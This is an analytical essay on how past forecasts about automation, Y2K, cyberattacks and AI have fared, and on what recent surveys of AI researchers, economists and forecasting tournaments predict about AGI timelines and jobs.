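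The advice failed for other reasons too. US regulators apply much stricter standards to software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover it. Mousa also cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Demand for scans also rose. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, each scan took less time to read, and doctors ordered many more.

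It is hard to say how much each of these mattered. The 36% figure comes from staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012, and one reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If so, law and insurance may have protected the profession more than the variety of its work did. Gans is hopeful about other occupations because radiology is thriving despite its exposure to AI. That inference is weak for jobs without similar legal protection, such as programming.

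Hinton now says he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was right about the direction but wrong about the timing, The Decoder reports. His forecast may also have discouraged some people from entering radiology, which would have made the shortage slightly worse and the forecast look more wrong. The doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

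Experts have also underestimated how quickly computers would improve. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the board game Go, told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at it. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed that it would take another ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Programs had been improving slowly by searching through possible moves, and AlphaGo added neural networks that had learned to judge positions. A forecaster extending the old trend could not have known when someone would find a better method.

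### Warnings of mass unemployment

The economist John Maynard Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), meaning unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He called the problem "a temporary phase of maladjustment", though he is sometimes remembered as predicting permanent joblessness. As The Japan Times (2024) points out, he avoided forecasts for the next five or ten years and wrote about the next hundred.

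Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold by 2030, and people to work perhaps fifteen hours a week. His forecast for living standards has held up well, but the fifteen-hour week almost certainly won't arrive by 2030. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the gains in productivity since, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. Keynes also thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the usual human effort. In the United States, farming's share of employment fell from about a fifth in 1930 to under 2% today. The work disappeared much as he expected, but people took other jobs instead of working less.

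A later and darker warning came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote around 1950 that automatic machines would cause unemployment beside which "even the depression of the thirties will seem a pleasant joke." American unemployment has never returned to its level in the worst years of the 1930s.

In March 1964 a group of academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor," and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. They had serious evidence: output per hour had been growing by more than 3.5% a year, unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and by their estimate 8 million people wanted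 work, twice the official count. They also claimed that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts.

Unemployment began to fall almost at once. Conversable Economist (2014) reports that it was about 5.0% in August 1964, when Johnson signed a law creating a commission on automation, and 3.8% when the commission reported in February 1966. The central claim of the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), was that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." The report attributed the earlier unemployment to weak demand.

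The commission reasoned that if workers produce more per hour, or if more people want jobs, total output has to grow to keep unemployment from rising. Shorter hours reduce the growth needed. The commission put productivity growth at 2.8% a year, expected the labor force to grow by 1.9% and found that average hours were falling by at least 0.3%. Output therefore had to grow by about 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.3 = 4.4% a year to hold unemployment steady. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by only 2.4% a year, too slowly even for the smaller labor force growth of that period, and unemployment rose. After 1960 it grew by slightly more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell.

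This was an imperfect test of the memorandum because the government had cut taxes in early 1964 and was sending more troops to Vietnam, and the committee had argued that military and space spending was hiding the effects of automation. The longer record is better evidence. Military and space spending took about 10% of national output in 1964, and defense takes roughly 3% now, yet the number of Americans with jobs has risen from about 69 million to more than 160 million. The committee had also expected productivity growth to keep accelerating, but it slowed after 1973.

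Congress set up the commission partly to calm people. The New York Review of Books said its task was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment." But the commission did not dismiss the harm to particular workers. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, and whole communities in Appalachia had not recovered. The commission proposed an income floor for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work. These proposals were close to some of the memorandum's remedies, although the commission had rejected the memorandum's forecast.

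In 1978, the BBC science series *Horizon* broadcast a program about microprocessors. The program's listing, reprinted in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026), described a driverless tractor and a warehouse without staff. It warned that the chips would "cost millions of jobs" and asked whether Britain had to accept "the widespread unemployment to come".

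Widespread unemployment did come. By the mid-1980s more than 3 million people in Britain were out of work, about twice as many as in 1978. Most economists blame that rise mainly on recession, high interest rates and the decline of heavy industry, though in 1985 the program's forecast might have seemed correct. Employment later recovered, from about 25 million people in work in 1978 to about 34 million now. Typing pools almost disappeared, and manufacturing jobs fell from around 7 million to under 3 million, though foreign competition contributed to that fall as well as automation.

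Across these cases, the forecasters were often right that machines would take over particular work. But they added up the losses and mistakenly treated the total as a forecast of unemployment. They had no comparable way to count jobs that did not exist yet. Reassuring employment totals are also incomplete, because a programmer hired twenty years later offsets a miner who never worked again.

### The year 2000 and the self-defeating forecast

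Many 20th-century computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. On January 1, 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900 and get ages, interest payments or expiry dates wrong. Programmers had known about the flaw for decades, and in the 1990s some began to warn that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail together. In 1998 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni estimated a 70% chance that the problem would cause a severe global recession.

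By common estimates, governments and companies spent $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on Y2K repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States. There was no recession in 2000 and no widespread power failure, but some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites for several hours.

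The warnings may have prevented the disaster by prompting repairs. They are most fairly read as forecasts of what would happen if nobody acted, so once people acted, nobody could directly test whether they were right. But the same defence is a convenient excuse for a wrong forecast, since anyone whose predicted disaster fails to arrive can claim to have prevented it.

The repairs don't fully excuse Yardeni's forecast. They were well under way by 1998, and his 70% estimate already took them into account. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

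The best evidence on the Y2K warnings comes from places that prepared little. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent far less than the United States and Britain, and none of them had a major breakdown. Many small businesses and schools also made few preparations and had little trouble. If repairs were all that prevented a collapse, these places should have suffered badly.

There are several replies. Countries that spent less often relied less on old, custom-written software, so they had less to fix. Foreign suppliers had already corrected the operating systems and banking programs these countries used. Countries that started late could learn from others which equipment was safe to ignore. News outlets also seldom report small failures, such as a few wrong invoices that a company has to correct in January.

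These replies explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Engineers testing payroll, billing and pension systems found real errors that would have caused failures, so the repairs did prevent harm. Predictions that power and transport would collapse depended largely on the fear that chips inside industrial equipment would stop working, but most of those chips turned out not to use the date in any way that mattered. The comparison with low spenders suggests that without repairs there would have been many expensive faults but probably no general breakdown, so only some of the money was well spent.

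The year-2000 problem was also unusually easy to prepare for, because everyone knew the cause and the exact deadline, and the flaw did not adapt to the repairs. With deliberate attacks, defenders don't know the method or the date in advance, and attackers adapt to the defenses.

### Waiting for a cyber Pearl Harbor

In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress that poorly protected computers were an "electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials repeated the comparison for decades. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction, kill people and paralyze the nation.

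No cyberattack has done the damage Panetta warned of in the United States, although hackers have cut off electricity elsewhere. Supporters of the warnings can point to better defenses, but the Senate blocked the cybersecurity law a month after Panetta pressed Congress to pass it, and the attack still did not come. Governments able to carry out such an attack may also have seen little reason to start a war with one.

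The warnings had no deadline, so they can never be proved wrong. They can, however, be restated as a yearly risk and compared with the 35 years since 1991, which passed without such an attack. If the risk had been 8% a year, the chance of getting through those years without an attack would have been only about 5%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. At 2% a year, the chance is about 49%, so the record can't rule out a 2% risk, which would mean a 38% chance of at least one such attack in the next 24 years. These figures assume a constant risk, but better tools for attackers or defenders would change it.

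### Why famous failures are a poor sample

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 well-known people whose dated claims about AI failed, 22 of them because they expected too much too soon. The exception is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who doubted that computers could play competent chess and lost to one in 1967. The list includes only claims that missed their deadlines, so it leaves out every success and can't show how often such predictions fail. This rule also makes overly cautious predictions harder to include. A prediction made in 2000 that AI will do something by 2010 can fail within ten years, but a prediction that it will take a century can be proved wrong only if it happens sooner.

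Less-quoted researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered the earlier failures. So for much of the period, most experts did not predict human-level AI within 20 years, contrary to the common complaint that experts always have.

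The failures are also less independent than they may appear in a long list. About 70% of the dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People who share assumptions tend to make the same mistakes, so 95 predictions from such groups provide much less evidence than 95 independent ones would.

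The early failures show that intelligent people with first-hand knowledge can badly misjudge how much work remains. That is a reason for wide ranges around any date, but not evidence that the event will never happen. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion missed its deadline by thirty years, but a computer did eventually win.

Coal-cutting machines, microprocessors and scan-reading software all left people with other work that they could do better or more cheaply than machines. These cases are useful evidence about AI that also leaves such work, but much weaker evidence about HLMI, which by definition would leave none. Christoph Herpfer, the economist who described the radiologist shortage to Quiroz-Gutierrez, concludes that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, but only as long as AI does not reach AGI.

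## What surveys of AI researchers and economists predict

If most jobs are safe only until AI reaches AGI, as Herpfer suggested, the timing of AGI matters a good deal. The usual way to estimate it is to survey AI researchers, who know the technology well but have no special training in forecasting. Surveys of economists cover how work will change if AI keeps improving.

### The AI Impacts surveys

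In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed the researchers it could reach who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent received $50. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so as not to attract or deter people with strong feelings about AI's dangers. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another 774 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

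*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date in the 2022 survey. For FAOL it was 2116, 48 years earlier than the previous date of 2164.

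Since 85% of the researchers did not answer, those who did may not be typical. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. To check, AI Impacts looked up details of many people who had not replied. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average person to take part, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, women were about two-thirds as likely. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, also took part less often, so a fuller response might have moved the date slightly earlier. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not dominate the survey, but most of these dates come from people who had not given the question much thought.

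### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

By their definitions, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time, and FAOL might even come first, because many tasks are not part of anyone's job. Yet the researchers predicted that FAOL would arrive 69 years after HLMI. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022, so it is not limited to one survey. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* points out that AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the respondents can't explain the gap either.

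Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences in the questionnaire. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This probably explains little of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers. Researchers asked for a probability within 20 years gave an average of 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL. Fear of disruption could account for that difference only if they believed there was about a two-in-three chance of some disaster stopping progress within 20 years.

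The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, people gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too. This left them with a very hard case in mind, and they could not consistently give an earlier date for all jobs than for that one. People who answered the HLMI question had not done this first. Thinking about hard cases may have improved the FAOL answers, or it may have fixed people's attention on one hard job, and we can't tell which from the survey.

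Some respondents may also see a job as more than a collection of tasks. A surgeon must combine many skills in one operation and take responsibility if it goes wrong, so a researcher could expect machines to do each task by 2047 and still doubt that a machine could replace the surgeon. But 69 years is a long time to get from automating every task to automating every job, especially with help from machines that outperform people at every task, including engineering.

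Grace and colleagues also used a method that avoids both definitions. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered while they worked in it, then extrapolated that pace. The median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, though the estimate doesn't cover areas that few of the respondents work in. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so most people who have heard of this survey have probably heard only the HLMI date.

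### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both forms. The table shows the median raw answers that Adamczewski reports.

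| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

Researchers who gave years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put the 50% point half as far in the future as those who gave probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found the same pattern. The gap grows when the question also changes from HLMI to full automation of labor (FAOL). Among researchers from the same population, surveyed in the same month, the typical one who gave years for HLMI saw an even chance that machines could do all human work within 20 years, while the typical one who gave probabilities for FAOL put that chance at 2%.

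One likely reason is that asking when an event will be 90% likely suggests to respondents that it will happen eventually, while asking for its chance within ten years makes it easy to answer zero. Neither form is clearly better, and the survey results can't be used to determine which produces more accurate dates.

Other framing effects can be far larger. Grace and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. When the question included the odds of other rare events as examples, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but such effects are a serious problem for any survey about rare disasters.

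The published dates also depend on how the researchers combined the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047. Averaging the years themselves would not have worked because a few people entered enormous numbers, which made the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but can hide a split in opinion. Many respondents thought FAOL was almost certain to arrive by 2100 and many others thought it almost certain not to, so the average for that year is a middle position that few of them held.

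Adamczewski preferred to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers and use the median curve, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Researchers still disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski is only moderately confident in merging the questions, and the choice is debatable because 2073 is a compromise between two groups who gave quite different answers. The advice to quote a range of years instead of a single date is easier to accept.

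### How the dates have moved

From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years, to 2047, in a little over a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for particular tasks were much steadier. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both covered 32 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a hit artist's. The 50% dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, although 11 moved later. The most distant forecasts were therefore the most sensitive to a year's news, probably because researchers have little else to base them on.

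Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks from the 2016 survey with later rounds, and the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. These shifts do not by themselves show that the 2016 respondents were too optimistic, because the later surveys included the same tasks whether or not AI had already done them, and respondents were asked how many years each would take. A respondent in 2023 could not give a date before 2023, so any task that the 2016 respondents expected by 2020 had to move later, even if AI had done it on time.

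Some of the surveys' forecasts can be checked against what AI can now do. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match people at translation by 2024, at writing school essays by 2026 and at driving trucks by 2027. Language models could translate and write good school essays by about 2023, somewhat earlier than predicted, and the date for trucks has not yet arrived. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Grace and colleagues note that nine months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Olympiad problems are much easier than open ones, but the result was an early sign that the researchers had been too cautious. These examples are too few to measure the forecasts' accuracy,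 but they give no reason to think that researchers were generally too optimistic.

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in October 2025 still described the results as coming soon. In a more recent survey of AI researchers about policy, more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, only about 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried, but the questions differ and wording strongly affects answers in these surveys, so the size of the change is uncertain.

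### LEAP and its AGI question

Unlike AI Impacts, which draws a new sample for each survey, LEAP returns to the same people, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 to run monthly surveys for three years. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three waves the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes.

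The April and May 2026 survey wave included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also has to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the institute's summary defines AGI differently, as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who saw only the footnote would think the forecast was about a more capable system.

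The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

People often quote these dates without the condition that AGI arrives this century. If there is an 80% chance that it does and, in that case, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. On the experts' figures, that happens around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers, but it is a fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 2047.

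The LEAP experts' later date is surprising because LEAP's AGI is in most respects easier to build than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and it can cost several times as much as a person. The LEAP experts also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. However, the panel includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than people who build AI, and its members had more time to think. LEAP also asked when more than half of its panelists would agree that AGI exists, and experts might argue for years about a system that met the definition. The panel is due to run for only three years, so it probably can't be polled in 2050.

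Panelists have raised their expectations since the panel began. In 2025 and 2026 they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are modest compared with the 13-year jump in the HLMI date, but such a coarse scale may hide larger changes, and the two ratings were only nine months apart.

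### Forecasting what other panelists will say

The main dispute over LEAP concerns its first wave, which asked panelists to forecast what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios: slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reported the results as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. Critics pointed out that a forecast of the panel's choices is not a probability that the scenario will happen.

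The share of a panel predicted to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of a dramatic leap in AI, after which 90% of the panel would choose "rapid". Otherwise, the panelist expects middling progress, and 10% of the panel would still choose "rapid". The expected share is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, or 26%, while the single most likely share is 10%. The panelist could reasonably give either figure, but both differ from the 20% chance of the leap. A vote share and a probability match only if the whole panel is sure to agree about what has happened.

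The institute asked panelists to predict a future vote by experts because nobody can objectively measure whether AI progress has been "rapid". The vote settles the question, so the institute can reward accurate answers. In December 2025 it accepted the criticism of its reporting and reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The new wording is accurate, but nobody can tell from it how likely the panelists thought the rapid scenario was.

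Another objection was that the slow scenario was too ambitious to represent slow progress. It included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and household robots that could unload a dishwasher. Someone who expected AI to stall had no closer option. The institute's researchers replied that "best match" covered slower futures too, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. People who disagree that much about what AI can do today could give the same answer about 2030 and mean quite different things. The AGI question also relies on a future vote, but panelists gave a probability, so the confusion over vote shares does not affect it.

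### What economists expect for jobs

Neither AI Impacts' survey nor LEAP's AGI question measures displacement. In its closest question, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much concern people should have that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. About 47% thought it deserved at least substantial concern, but that is not a forecast that it will happen.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected numerical forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and although experts earned $100 an hour, only about 3% of the 4,866 invited completed it. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known names such as Nobel laureates.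 Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for views that led people to decline.

Respondents gave one overall forecast and separate forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and robot taxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. All three scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone used it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were slightly more skeptical, giving the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%.

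The table gives the median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 and for yearly economic growth in the late 2040s. Labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid | Growth, overall | Growth, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 60.0% | 54.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
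| General public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI professionals expect much faster growth than economists do, but only slightly fewer people in the workforce. None of the median forecasts comes close to an end to human work. A participation rate of 55% would be the lowest in the United States in decades, but rates below 60% were normal before large numbers of women took paid jobs.

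Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labor force participation that the economists expect in the rapid scenario. They start from the February 2026 rate of 62%, so the expected fall to 55.0% is 7 points. In the slow scenario, where AI should displace few people, the economists expect aging and other causes to lower the rate by 2.8 points, to 59.2%. The difference between the scenarios is 4.2 points, which is about 60% of the fall in the rapid scenario, or 55% if the fall is measured from the early 2025 rate of 62.6%. In an adult population of about 270 million, 4.2 points is some 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

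As they acknowledge, a world with rapid AI progress probably differs in other ways from one with slow progress, so the gap between the scenarios is not purely an effect of AI. Leaving the labor force is also different from losing a job. In a richer economy, some people would retire early by choice, while people who lost their jobs and kept looking for work would still count as part of the labor force.

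The Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of 62.1% in the late 2040s, 3.8 points above the economists' overall forecast. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expect 59.2%, which is 2.9 points below the official figure, so most of their pessimism concerns demographics or other trends. If the official projection is right about those, the economists' forecast will be too low even if they have judged AI's effects correctly.

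The economists were very uncertain, which the medians don't show. When Karger and colleagues combined every economist's range of possibilities for the rapid scenario, the middle 80% for labor force participation ran from about 45% to 65%. The top of that range is above today's rate. The combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

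Under rapid AI progress, economists expected business and analytical jobs to still make up about a fifth of the labor force in 2050. They expected industrial and skilled trade jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%. These forecasts differ from the common view that AI will replace office workers but not skilled tradespeople. Superforecasters and AI professionals came closer to that view, forecasting that business and analytical jobs would make up 16% and 18% of the labor force, respectively. The economists may have been thinking of robots, which are highly capable in the rapid scenario, or they may just have extrapolated the long decline of factory work.

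### Why economists disagree

A variance decomposition divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. An economist's overall forecast is, in effect, an average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Two economists can disagree because they assign the scenarios different probabilities, or because they expect different effects in the same scenario.

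The economists' median participation forecasts for 2050 are 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. If an economist moves 20 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their overall forecast falls by roughly 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84 points. Two economists who both assume rapid progress can easily differ by far more than that. This helps explain why disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.2% of the variance in participation forecasts.

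Karger and colleagues present the result as evidence against Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that economists largely agree on the economics and differ over whether transformative AI will arrive. The survey does not settle the question, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 but its forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could both expect moderate progress until 2030, but one might expect AI to surpass people by 2035 and the other might expect it to level off. Their 2050 forecasts would differ because they expect different AI progress, but the decomposition would count the difference as disagreement about economic effects.

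The other reason is that these economists hardly disagreed about how likely the rapid scenario was. The middle half gave it a 7% to 20% chance, and opinions that vary so little can't explain much of the variation in anything else. Views about AI would probably have explained more if the sample had included many people who were nearly certain of rapid progress. The result still suggests that better forecasts of AI capability would not by themselves make these economists agree about jobs, but it doesn't show that the pace of AI makes little difference to jobs.

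### Uncertain economists who want preparation

Other surveys ask economists for an opinion instead of a number. In 2025, the Clark Center, which polls a panel of leading American economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. Most economists were again uncertain in a May 2026 Clark Center poll. That July, a group of economists published a letter urging preparation for AI's effects.

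One economist may answer "uncertain" because the evidence on jobs so far is mixed, another because the chance seems close to 50%, and a third because the effect might or might not be big enough to count as substantial. A poll of this kind can't distinguish economists who expect little to happen from those who think either a boom or a collapse is possible.

The letter and the poll are consistent if the economists are uncertain in the second sense. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance. If it happened, they gave labor force participation about a 14% chance of falling below 45% by 2050. Together, these imply about a 2% chance of both happening. A fall that large would mean more than 45 million people leaving the workforce at today's population. Someone can think this very unlikely and still want the government to prepare for it, just as people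 insure their houses without expecting a fire. The poll and the letter would conflict only if the case for preparing depended on a confident forecast of mass job loss.

The letter is weaker evidence of economists' opinions than the poll, because people sign letters they agree with and nobody counts those who decline. But support for some kind of preparation extends beyond the signatories. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists favored retraining workers for an economy with AI, although their median growth forecast was an unremarkable 2.5% a year. Only 37% favored a universal basic income, and 14% favored a job guarantee.

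## Forecasting tournaments and predictions that have come due

Most of the forecasts in these surveys concern dates decades away, so nobody can score them yet. But experts and superforecasters have also answered questions about the next few months or years, and many of those questions have now resolved.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the 169 experts and superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts on those questions with what happened.

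AI progress surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
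| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 2.3% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, and an 8.6% forecast scores 0.84. The experts were less wrong, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The four mistakes in the table were not independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected and this raised all the results together. The table may therefore show one large misjudgment counted four times.

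The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. The forecasters may have underrated software, which can improve without new factories, and overrated technologies that depend on large and expensive equipment. If so, forecasts about AI could be too cautious about office work and too optimistic about robots.

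Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on those. A "no change" rule would fail on benchmark scores that climb every year, so its success must have come mainly from the other questions.

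Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one more accurate than five-sixths of the group. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but none that they were more accurate than assuming the trend would continue. These results are a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one expert's opinion, and to ask why if the median differs from the trend.

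### Short-range accuracy and views on 2100

Participants also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where past data were clear, as with global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on risk by 2100, hoping that track records would help show whose long-range judgments to trust. Every correlation was close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate.

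Forecasters who expect catastrophe and those who dismiss it have equally good records on near-term questions. For anyone relying on long-range forecasts, this matters more than the misses on AI benchmarks, because near-term accuracy is one of the few checks available on forecasts for 2100. If the accurate forecasters had mostly shared one view of the risks, that would have been a reason to favor it.

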